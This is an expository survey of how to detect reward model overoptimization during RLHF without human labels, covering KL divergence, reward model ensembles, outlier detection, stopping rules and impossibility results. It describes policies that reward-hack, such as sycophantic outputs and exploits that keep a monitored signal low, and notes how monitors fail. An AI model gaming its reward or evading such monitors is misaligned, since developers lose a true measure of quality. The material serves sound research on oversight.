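# Detecting reward model overoptimization during training without gold labels

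## What has to be detected, and how a signal is judged

Developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a second neural network that imitates human preferences. In reward model overoptimization, the score keeps rising, but past some point the answers stop improving or get worse. Nobody rates the answers during training, so the failure can go unnoticed until the run is over. Researchers have proposed several quantities that might reveal it earlier, all computable without human ratings.

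### From comparisons to a score

The training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, so this fine-tuned model is the starting policy. People then compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time.

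The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores. Developers minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

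where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability: a difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%. Since only differences enter, adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A reward of 3 has no meaning by itself, and no absolute level of reward marks the point at which to start worrying.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models in this way to summarize Reddit posts, and they subtracted a penalty from the score:

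$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The fraction compares how likely the answer is under the current policy and under the starting policy. Its logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one style of answer and to keep its answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

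### The shape of an overoptimized run

Training maximizes the proxy reward, a score that stands in for true quality, which is called the gold reward. In a typical overoptimized run, the proxy reward rises throughout, while the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls.

The standard demonstration of overoptimization is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They trained policies against the proxies alone and scored the answers with both the gold and proxy models. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. They also fitted a formula to the gold curve that can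 be used to calculate where it peaks.

Real people produce a similar picture. Stiennon and colleagues optimized a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, some lightly and some hard, and asked labelers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization helped. Under heavier optimization human preference fell away from what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two became anti-correlated. (These points are separate policies with different values of $\beta$, so the curve is not the history of one run.)

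Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from his course on RLHF, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns a high proxy reward even on fresh prompts, but that reward is no longer a good measure of quality. Testing on held-out prompts, the usual safeguard in machine learning, therefore does not help if the same reward model scores the responses. Lambert's example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and rolled back three days later because the model would validate almost anything a user told it. The training run had looked good on OpenAI's metrics.

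### Why the gold reward is missing

Comparing the two curves would show overoptimization directly, but nobody has the gold curve during training, partly because human labels are expensive. The training set of Stiennon and colleagues took thousands of labeler hours. Gao and colleagues point out that small effects need many labels. Estimating how often people prefer one policy's answers to another's, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes about 2,500 comparisons for each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). Labels also arrive late. Stiennon and colleagues sent comparisons to their labelers in large batches and retrained between batches, whereas a policy in training changes with every update.

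A more basic reason to monitor without gold labels is that needing a steady supply of them would bring back the work that the reward model was supposed to save. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that developers build a reward model so that they don't have to ask a human about every answer the policy generates. The 31,000 prompts used for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, for example, had no human labels.

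A signal, in what follows, is a quantity that developers can compute during training without gold labels and that is meant to reveal overoptimization. The proposals fall into a few families:

- growth in KL divergence and in answer length. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers already follow KL closely, because a very large value can indicate a bug;
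- disagreement among several reward models about the same answer;
- outliers in a reward model's latent space, the space of internal vectors by which it represents answers;
- patterns in the policy's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and in its gradients (the changes that training makes to its weights);
- the log-probabilities that the policy assigns to answers.

### Three jobs under one name

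Papers often use "detection" for quite different tasks. Flagging a response means deciding whether a particular answer earned its score illegitimately. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) works at this level, comparing the policy's internal vectors on eight overoptimized answers and eight normal ones. Finding the peak means identifying the checkpoint with the highest average quality. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. A policy can produce a few absurd answers while average quality is still improving, and average quality can fall because every answer has become slightly padded, even if no single answer is bad enough to flag.

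Ranking runs means ordering whole training runs by how badly they overoptimize, so that a developer can choose between reward models, for example, or between values of $\beta$. A quantity that climbs at the same steady pace from the first step to the last could order runs perfectly and still not show when to stop any of them. Testing a ranking signal also takes many runs, because a signal that works on two or three may fail on others. *SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems, reports that the onset of reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designer would not endorse) depends on the training recipe and on chance, and that a model's initial propensity to hack is not enough to predict it.

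Detecting overoptimization is also different from preventing it, though many papers do both. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), for example, has both "detecting" and "mitigating" in its subtitle. If developers subtract a signal from the reward and the final policy improves, that is good evidence for the penalty, but it doesn't show whether monitoring the signal alone would have revealed where quality peaked. A signal that reveals the peak when monitored may also fail as a penalty. Once it enters the reward, training pushes against it, and the policy may find ways to keep it low without giving up the exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that developers use training-time monitors in general to stop runs or regularize the loss, which exposes the monitors to the same pressure that spoiled the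 reward model.

### Scoring a signal

For peak-finding, researchers usually report the correlation between the signal and the gold reward across the checkpoints of a run. They may also report the lead or lag, which is the number of training steps by which the signal turns before or after the gold reward does. After a late warning, a developer who has saved earlier checkpoints can go back to a better one, losing some computing time. If the developer stops training in response to a warning that comes too early, the model misses the quality that further training would have added.

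Researchers can measure a detector's lag only as precisely as they can locate the turning point. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in the judge that supplied the reward so that they could see when the policy began to exploit them. They defined the onset as the earliest step at which both the gap between the biased and clean rewards and the share of high-scoring answers that used the shortcut had passed their thresholds. Across twelve pairs of thresholds, the estimated onset fell between steps 460 and 466 in one run but ranged from 301 to 443 in another. That range is too wide to judge whether a detector was fifty steps late in the second run.

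The common measure for flagging responses is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher signal value than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but a monitor in use does, and someone has to set it without gold labels. With a threshold, one can also measure precision (the fraction of alarms that are correct), recall (the fraction of bad cases that set off an alarm), and the false-alarm rate (the fraction of healthy cases that set one off). A case is healthy if the gold reward is still rising or steady.

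Under these definitions, a detector's false-alarm rate depends on which runs are counted as healthy. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, simulated a computing platform on which 60% of the RLHF runs overoptimize, with gold scores peaking between 55% and 75% of the way through. One of their baselines stops every RLHF run at 65% progress, whatever its metrics show. It has 100% recall and 57% precision, which is roughly the share of overoptimizing runs in the mix and would fall if that share fell. They report that it falsely stops 64.5% of healthy RLHF runs, but this can hardly be right, since a rule that stops every RLHF run stops all the healthy ones. The figure does fit a count that includes the platform's other fine-tuning jobs, which the rule never stops. Adding such easy cases to the healthy group lowers any detector's false-alarm rate without improving the detector.

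### Why a high correlation proves little

Most quantities in a training run drift in one direction, so they correlate with each other even when they are unrelated. For example, if ten checkpoints have gold rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 7.5 and 7, the checkpoint number (1 to 10) has a correlation of 0.95 with gold reward. But the checkpoint number keeps rising after gold reward peaks at the eighth checkpoint, so it can't show when to stop training.

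A step counter is a realistic baseline for comparison. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 for a signal computed from the policy's log-probabilities, a range that a step counter can reach. The paper's case is stronger because it also compares the steps at which the signal and its measure of quality peaked. A step counter always peaks at the last step, so it fails that test whenever quality peaks earlier.

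Another way to remove the trend is to correlate changes in the signal with changes in true quality between neighboring checkpoints. A step counter fails this test because it changes by the same amount every time. The signal can also be tested on runs that peak at very different times and on runs that never peak. These checks matter more for KL divergence than for most signals, since Gao and colleagues found that it increases monotonically during reinforcement learning.

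### What stands in for the gold reward

To test a signal, researchers need a reference measure that stands in for true quality. They use four kinds.

A gold reward model, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, can easily be queried as often as needed, but it misses any difference between the labels and what people actually want. It may also share errors with the proxy because both are the same kind of network. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic used a similar method. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one for training and the other as a check. They called the results inconclusive because the two reward models might share errors.

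A language model judge, whether a single model such as GPT-4 or a panel, can miss an exploit that produces the kind of answer it favors. In Wang and colleagues' planted-bias experiments, a policy that had learned to praise its own answers scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, against 33.3 for a policy trained without the planted bias. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models from different companies, which reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but they still describe the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth.

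Human raters can miss faults that make an answer more pleasing or more convincing. In OpenAI's A/B tests, users preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o. Careful raters are also noisy. The researchers on the summarization project agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons.

A program that checks answers, by running unit tests on code or comparing a number with the solution, can miss any flaw it doesn't test for. The survey by Wang and colleagues mentions lucky guesses and invented reasoning that ends in the right result. Such programs also work only where an answer is checkable, which excludes summaries, advice and most of the other open-ended writing that developers train reward models to judge.

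## What theory says a label-free signal can show

A signal computed without gold labels cannot, by itself, prove that quality has fallen. Imagine two people who would label every comparison in a reward model's training set the same way but disagree about long bulleted advice, which the training set doesn't contain. The first person likes it and the second finds it padded. Suppose a policy trained against the reward model drifts toward such advice, so that the gold reward is still rising by the first person's standard but has already peaked by the second's. An alarm at this point would be correct for the second person and false for the first. The weights, rewards, KL divergence and activations are the same under both standards, so no calculation on the run can determine whether the alarm is correct.

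Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that when a fixed program accepts or rejects each answer during training, a monitor cannot tell from the training record alone whether the program is accepting wrong answers. They compare two worlds with the same prompts, program, starting policy and training algorithm. The program accepts every correct answer in both worlds, but in the second it also accepts some wrong ones. The monitor can see all the prompts, answers and verdicts, along with the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients. Because the training procedure never uses correctness, this record has the same probability distribution in both worlds. A monitor that flags 90% of runs in the second world therefore also flags 90% of runs in the first.

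The reward curve can't show whether the share of correct answers is rising or falling. Suppose, for illustration, that the program accepts 60% of answers early in training and 80% later, while the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones grows from 10% to 40%. Reward has risen by a third, but the share of correct answers has dropped from 54% to 48%. Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help either. Moya and colleagues show that, for any accepted answer, some possible assignment of correctness makes the monitor's verdict wrong at least half the time. A label helps because it rules out every assignment that contradicts it.

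A learned reward model has a slight advantage over their fixed program because it is trained on human comparisons, which carry some information about the gold reward. But *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) finds that several reward functions will often fit the same data, even with infinite data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, like the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores, but ambiguity about the reward for the answers the policy is moving toward matters here.

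This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out signals that work in practice. Moya and colleagues let correctness vary while they hold the starting policy fixed, which removes any link between the two. Real language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, and their activations may well differ between genuine solutions and exploits. A detector can use that difference, but someone has to confirm it with labels, and it may not carry over to a new model or a new exploit. For KL divergence, disagreement and outliers, the theory is developed enough to state the required assumptions fairly precisely.

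### KL divergence and the location of the peak

To read quality off the KL divergence, a developer has to know how the one depends on the other. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the form

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $R$ is the gold reward gained since the start of training. The constant $a$ governs the early gains, and $b$ governs how quickly they erode. The slope of this curve is $a - b\ln d - b$, which reaches zero at

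$$d^{*} = \exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}^{*} = \exp\!\left(\frac{2a}{b} - 2\right).$$

For example, with $a = 1$, the peak falls near 20 nats if $b = 0.4$ and near 7.4 nats if $b = 0.5$. A 25% error in $b$ therefore moves the peak by a factor of almost three. The gold reward changes less, because the curve is fairly flat near its top. A developer who stops at 20 nats when the peak is at 7.4 gets a gold reward of 1.12 instead of 1.36. One who stops at 7.4 nats when the peak is at 20 loses less, getting 1.63 instead of 1.79.

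Fitting either constant requires gold rewards at several values of KL. Gao and colleagues could get these from their synthetic gold model, but a developer in an ordinary run does not have them. The developer could reuse constants from an earlier experiment, and some of the findings support this. Gao and colleagues could keep $a$ the same for reward models of different sizes, with $b$ changing smoothly, and policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL. But the constants also change with the amount of preference data, and the form of the curve depends on the optimization method. For best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, the fitted curve is $d(a - bd)$, and the same gain takes much less KL. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimized. They point out that a policy can change in ways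 that add KL without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot. They also doubt that the reinforcement-learning form holds near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

The formula summarizes measurements and does not explain why gold reward should fall at all. In the simplest model of error, it doesn't. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of gold reward:

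$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. The gap between the proxy and gold rewards keeps widening, but the gold reward never starts to fall, so a widening gap, even if someone could measure it, would not show that training had gone on too long. Gao and colleagues attribute declines in gold reward mainly to the reward model's failures outside its training distribution. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

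### When a small KL divergence is no reassurance

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that overoptimization can be severe even when KL divergence from the starting policy is small, although the fitted curve implies otherwise. The paper writes the proxy reward as gold reward plus error and considers how the error is distributed over the starting policy's answers. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. When the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the gold reward is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the starting policy.

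Suppose, for example, that the probability of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before raises its average proxy reward by about 10 points or more, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. With errors above a million, one answer in 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the KL divergence drops to about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with probability $e^{-t}$, either policy would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

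In the heavy-tailed case, a KL monitor would show almost nothing, but a plot of individual rewards would show a few answers accounting for nearly the whole gain. That pattern does not prove that those rewards are wrong. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and the rare, huge returns are real profits.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty. They are more worried about developers who cap KL or keep adjusting the penalty to hold KL at a target. Once the proxy reward is large, making the rare errors more extreme raises it more than keeping the other answers good.

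They also checked the reward distributions of two open reward models and found mostly light tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal. A search for token sequences with unusually high reward found only very improbable sequences. Using the best of them 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse cases.

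Light-tailed error does not guarantee safety either. If the error is also independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty toward zero raises the optimal policy's gold reward without bound. But Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, so that whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make the answer worse. In their example of how dependence can undo the result, the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only answers of middling quality have any error. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks out middling answers with large errors, and quality stops improving. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and classifies outcomes by how strongly they show Goodhart's law, which says that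 a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Bounding the reward removes the heavy-tailed problem but may distort the goal where extreme outcomes matter. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. For a broad class of reward tails, capping the Rényi divergence then limits how far the proxy reward can rise. The choice of divergence also matters for monitoring, because Rényi divergence can be large when KL is close to zero. In the invented example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats for the first policy and 18.4 for the second, while KL is 0.15 and 0.0003. A monitor would still have to sample one of the rare answers to detect the change, and at one in 100,000 it could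 easily miss them.

### A stopping rule and the bound it needs

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a stopping rule with a guarantee, which KL cannot provide. They study small decision problems with finitely many states and actions. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a vector that records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected reward is the dot product of this vector with the reward vector. The achievable occupancy measures fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. The angle between the proxy and gold reward vectors, measured within the directions the polytope spans, shows how much the rewards differ. At an angle of zero, they rank all policies identically.

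This picture gives another reason why the gold reward peaks. Training starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction of the proxy reward. The gold reward also rises as long as the angle between the proxy and gold directions is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the gold reward.

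The rule follows from some simple geometry. Suppose a developer is confident that the angle between proxy and gold is at most $\theta$. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the policy's latest step and the proxy direction. If $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, at least one gold reward that fits the developer's bound is falling. That is the same as saying that $\cos\varphi$ is less than $\sin\theta$, and $\cos\varphi$ can be calculated without labels: it is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, as a fraction of the fastest possible rate. The developer stops at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

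$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R \rVert,$$

where $J$ is expected proxy reward, $\eta$ the occupancy measure, $R$ the proxy reward vector and $M$ the projection onto the directions the polytope spans. With $\theta$ at 30 degrees, training stops once the proxy climbs at less than half its maximum rate. At 10 degrees the threshold is 17% of that rate, and at 60 degrees it is 87%.

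The guarantee therefore depends on $\theta$. If the true angle is larger than the developer assumed, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as training without the rule. If the angle is smaller, the rule is safe but stops training too soon. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or directly, with an expensive evaluation of the true reward, which requires gold labels.

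Even with a correct bound, the rule gives false alarms by design, because it stops training as soon as any candidate gold reward would fall, including when most of the others would still be rising. Karwowski and colleagues tested it on 30,400 simulated cases, and in 19.3% of them gold reward rose at first and then fell. The rule prevented every one of these falls, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

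Applying the rule to a language model would be hard. The states are all the texts the model might have written so far, and the actions are all the possible next tokens, so a developer could estimate the occupancy measure only by sampling. Karwowski and colleagues warn that, in general, such estimates may be noisy and take a lot of computation.

### What disagreement leaves out

When several reward models score the same answer, an error that they all share does not make them disagree. Suppose there are $M$ of them, with scores on a common scale. Each score equals the gold reward plus an error of variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $r$. If $r$ is not negative, each error splits into a shared part with variance $rs^2$ and a private part with variance $(1-r)s^2$. Differences between the scores cancel the shared part. Averaging the scores shrinks the private part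 and leaves the shared part intact. This gives

$$\text{expected disagreement} = s^2(1-r),$$

$$\text{error variance of the mean} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right).$$

Disagreement here is the sample variance of the scores, which divides by $M-1$. With five models, an error variance of $s^2 = 1$ for each model and a correlation of $r = 0.8$ between their errors, the expected disagreement is 0.2 and the error variance of the mean is 0.84. Using disagreement to estimate that error variance would therefore understate it by a factor of about four. Fifty models would reduce the error variance only to 0.804. An ensemble with more disagreement can also have a more reliable mean, since lowering the correlation to 0.2 with five models would raise the expected disagreement to 0.8 but reduce the error variance to 0.36.

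*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) develops this into a general theory. Afrin and Shihab divide by $M$ when computing disagreement, so the 0.2 above becomes 0.16. They express the loss from correlation as an effective number of independent models, $M/(1 + (M-1)r)$, which is about 1.2 for the five models in the example. They estimate about 1.5 for a real panel of four.

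They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal the shared error. Any quantity that averages zero over the candidate answers, such as how much more flattering than average each answer is, can be added to the gold reward and subtracted from every model's error without changing the scores or the disagreement between models. But this may change which answers have the highest gold reward. This is the same argument as the one about the two people, applied to a panel of reward models.

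A rise in disagreement during training can thus mean that the policy has found answers on which the models make different mistakes. Flat disagreement can mean either that the run is healthy or that the policy is exploiting a mistake all the models share. Disagreement will follow the gold reward only if the private and shared errors grow together as the policy moves. The algebra does not guarantee this, so it has to be tested with trained ensembles. Disagreement can also cause false alarms. If one model is stricter than the rest about medical questions, for example, disagreement rises on every medical prompt even though the ranking of the answers stays the same.

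Optimization makes the shared error matter more. Afrin and Shihab consider a generator that writes $K$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score, and they bound the expected amount by which that score overstates quality. If the errors are normally distributed, and ignoring any constant offset for the prompt, the bound is $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, where $v$ is the variance of the error in the average score. With $v = 0.84$, it is about 2.4 for 32 candidates and 3.4 for 1,000. The bound extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the same assumptions about the errors hold conditional on all earlier candidates and scores. Afrin and Shihab warn that this condition can fail in policy training, where the policy keeps changing in response to the scores.

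Noise in the reference measure makes a disagreement signal harder to test. When a single stronger judge stands in for true quality, its random error enters every model's estimated error and looks like a mistake the models share. Two judges with independent errors would solve this problem, because their noise cancels when the errors measured against each are compared. But the two held-out judges that Afrin and Shihab tried, from different model families, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the choice of judge can determine whether a signal appears to work on open-ended writing.

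### Outliers and harmless errors

Outlier detectors rely on a reward model being less accurate on answers unlike those in its training data. That is reasonable to expect, but an answer's distance from the training data only shows that the reward model is untested there. A policy that has learned to write better answers than any in the training set will also produce outliers. Outlier detectors can also miss errors, because a reward model can learn a mistake from typical data. Gao and colleagues describe a case in which longer answers are better only because they tend to be more informative. A reward model that learns to score length itself will overrate an uninformative answer of ordinary length.

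Some reward model errors also have little effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on the growth of gold reward under policy-gradient training, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. Training raises an answer's probability in proportion to how often the policy already writes it and how far its proxy reward exceeds the policy's current average. A wrong score below the starting policy's average is therefore usually harmless, because training makes the answer less likely anyway. The exceptions are the very best answers, which training should reinforce, and answers so similar to high-scoring ones that they become more likely too.

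Wrong scores also do little harm when the starting policy hardly ever writes the answers in question. The disastrous policies that Kwa and colleagues describe do exploit such answers, but that result is about what policies exist, whereas Shang and colleagues follow the path that training actually takes. Shang and colleagues also keep rewards between −1 and 1, which excludes heavy tails. Their guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on, and overoptimization is a problem of long training. In a simple case (feature vectors of length 1 and reward errors of at most 1), keeping the policy within 1% of the one that the gold reward would have produced requires the mis-scored answers to have a total starting probability of at most about one in a million after one unit of training time, and about four in 100 billion after two.

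Some reward errors help training. When a mediocre answer is common and the best answer is rare, training on the true reward can move nearly all the probability onto the mediocre answer and keep it there for an arbitrarily long time. In one simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best answer a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the policy stalled on the mediocre answer. When they wrongly scored that answer at −1 as well, the policy moved to the best one without stalling. The harmful errors are undeserved high scores and undeserved middling scores for bad answers that the policy already writes often. The second kind can delay improvement without any reward hacking.

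An outlier with a below-average score is a poor reason to stop a run, since the policy is already moving away from it. A high-scoring outlier that keeps appearing in the policy's own samples deserves more attention. These results hold for a simplified policy with exact gradients and a single prompt, so Shang and colleagues also tested their categories on real language models. They trained each of four models against 13 reward models and scored the results with a separate gold reward model. They then modified the usual accuracy measure for reward models to ignore harmless, low-scoring mistakes. The modified measure was usually better than the standard one at predicting which reward models would raise gold reward most, but its correlation with the actual gain stayed below 0.4. Even with labels that show which rankings are wrong, it is hard to predict how much those errors will matter in training.

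## KL and length growth against measured quality

KL divergence and answer length take almost no extra compute to monitor, because training already produces the numbers needed to calculate them. KL should also be informative, because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from the data the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more data may not fix this. If the reward model is too simple to match human preferences exactly, even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers won't generally produce the best reward model for later answers. KL measures how far the answers have moved, but not how much accuracy the reward model has lost as a result.

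### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the KL divergence at a single position, where $h$ is the text so far:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{a} \pi(a\mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid h)}.$$

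The sum runs over the vocabulary, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the starting policy. Computing the full sum at every position takes a lot of compute, so training programs often look only at the token the policy sampled and record the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for it to the reference model's. The average of this log-ratio over many sampled tokens approaches the exact value.

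Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the starting policy gives each 50%. The exact KL is 0.19 nats. The log-ratio is 0.47 when the policy writes the first token and −0.92 when it writes the second, so a single sample estimates the KL poorly and can be negative. A common alternative is to record $q - 1 - \ln q$, where $q$ is the starting policy's probability for the token divided by the current policy's. It has the same average, is never negative, and varies less in this example (0.10 for the first token and 0.58 for the second).

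Summing the log-ratios over an answer's tokens gives an estimate of the KL for whole answers, which is the quantity Gao and colleagues use in their formulas. At an average of 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token answer contributes 5 nats and a 200-token answer contributes 10. A policy can therefore double its KL by writing answers twice as long, even if its average KL per token stays the same. Averaging over tokens removes this effect, so interpreting a KL threshold requires knowing whether the program reports the sum or the average.

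The code that handles the KL term can also be wrong. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, describes a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library for this kind of training. Under one setting, the code that corrected the KL term used a ratio averaged over the whole answer instead of a separate ratio for each token. According to Bajaj, the loss and reward curves looked normal, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification. Even a formula that estimates KL correctly may be unsuitable as a penalty, because differentiating the log-ratio on fixed sampled tokens does not generally give the gradient of KL (*Probe with Participation Trophies*).

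### The curve in a healthy run

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no KL penalty, and leveled off under stronger penalties. The proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL, so in an unpenalized run it rose by about the same amount at every step.

Practitioners look for two departures from this pattern. A sudden jump in KL suggests that an update has destabilized the policy or that the code has a bug. A rise in KL without a matching rise in reward suggests that the policy is changing in ways that training does not reward. Both are useful warnings, but neither is typical of overoptimization, in which KL and proxy reward keep rising together.

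How fast KL grows also depends on the optimizer's settings. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent copy of itself, which indirectly slows its movement away from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues observed that this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but could not explain why.

### Where gold reward peaked

Gao and colleagues' main runs used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, no KL penalty, and proxy reward models trained on 90,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. With larger reward models, the erosion constant in their formula was smaller, so the policy could move further before gold reward peaked. A KL threshold set with a small reward model would therefore stop training too early with a large one. Policy size had little effect on where the peak fell, but they compared only two sizes (1.2 billion and 6 billion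 parameters), which is weak evidence that a developer could find the peak with a small policy and reuse it for a larger one.

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels partway through would move the peak again. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case by assuming that its constants stay the same after each retraining and that distances, measured as the square root of KL, add up. With $k$ equal stages, the extended formula puts the peak at $k$ times the original distance, or $k^2$ times the original KL, so a single retraining halfway through would quadruple the KL at which gold reward peaks. They did not test this projection and expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

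The same KL can also reflect different amounts of optimization under different methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, KL has an exact formula, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and only about 10 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning uses far more KL because each step builds on the last, whereas best-of-$n$ searches close to the starting policy. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more similar, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak.

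*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as KL increases in best-of-$n$ and similar sampling methods. A developer who labels answers at several values of $n$ and finds a peak therefore does not need to look for a higher one. The proof does not establish where the peak is.

### What KL penalties do to the curve

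A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, so varying its strength is a way to test whether KL determines gold reward. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using penalties of different strengths. At any given KL, gold reward was about the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, much like stopping the run early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold without improving the answers. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

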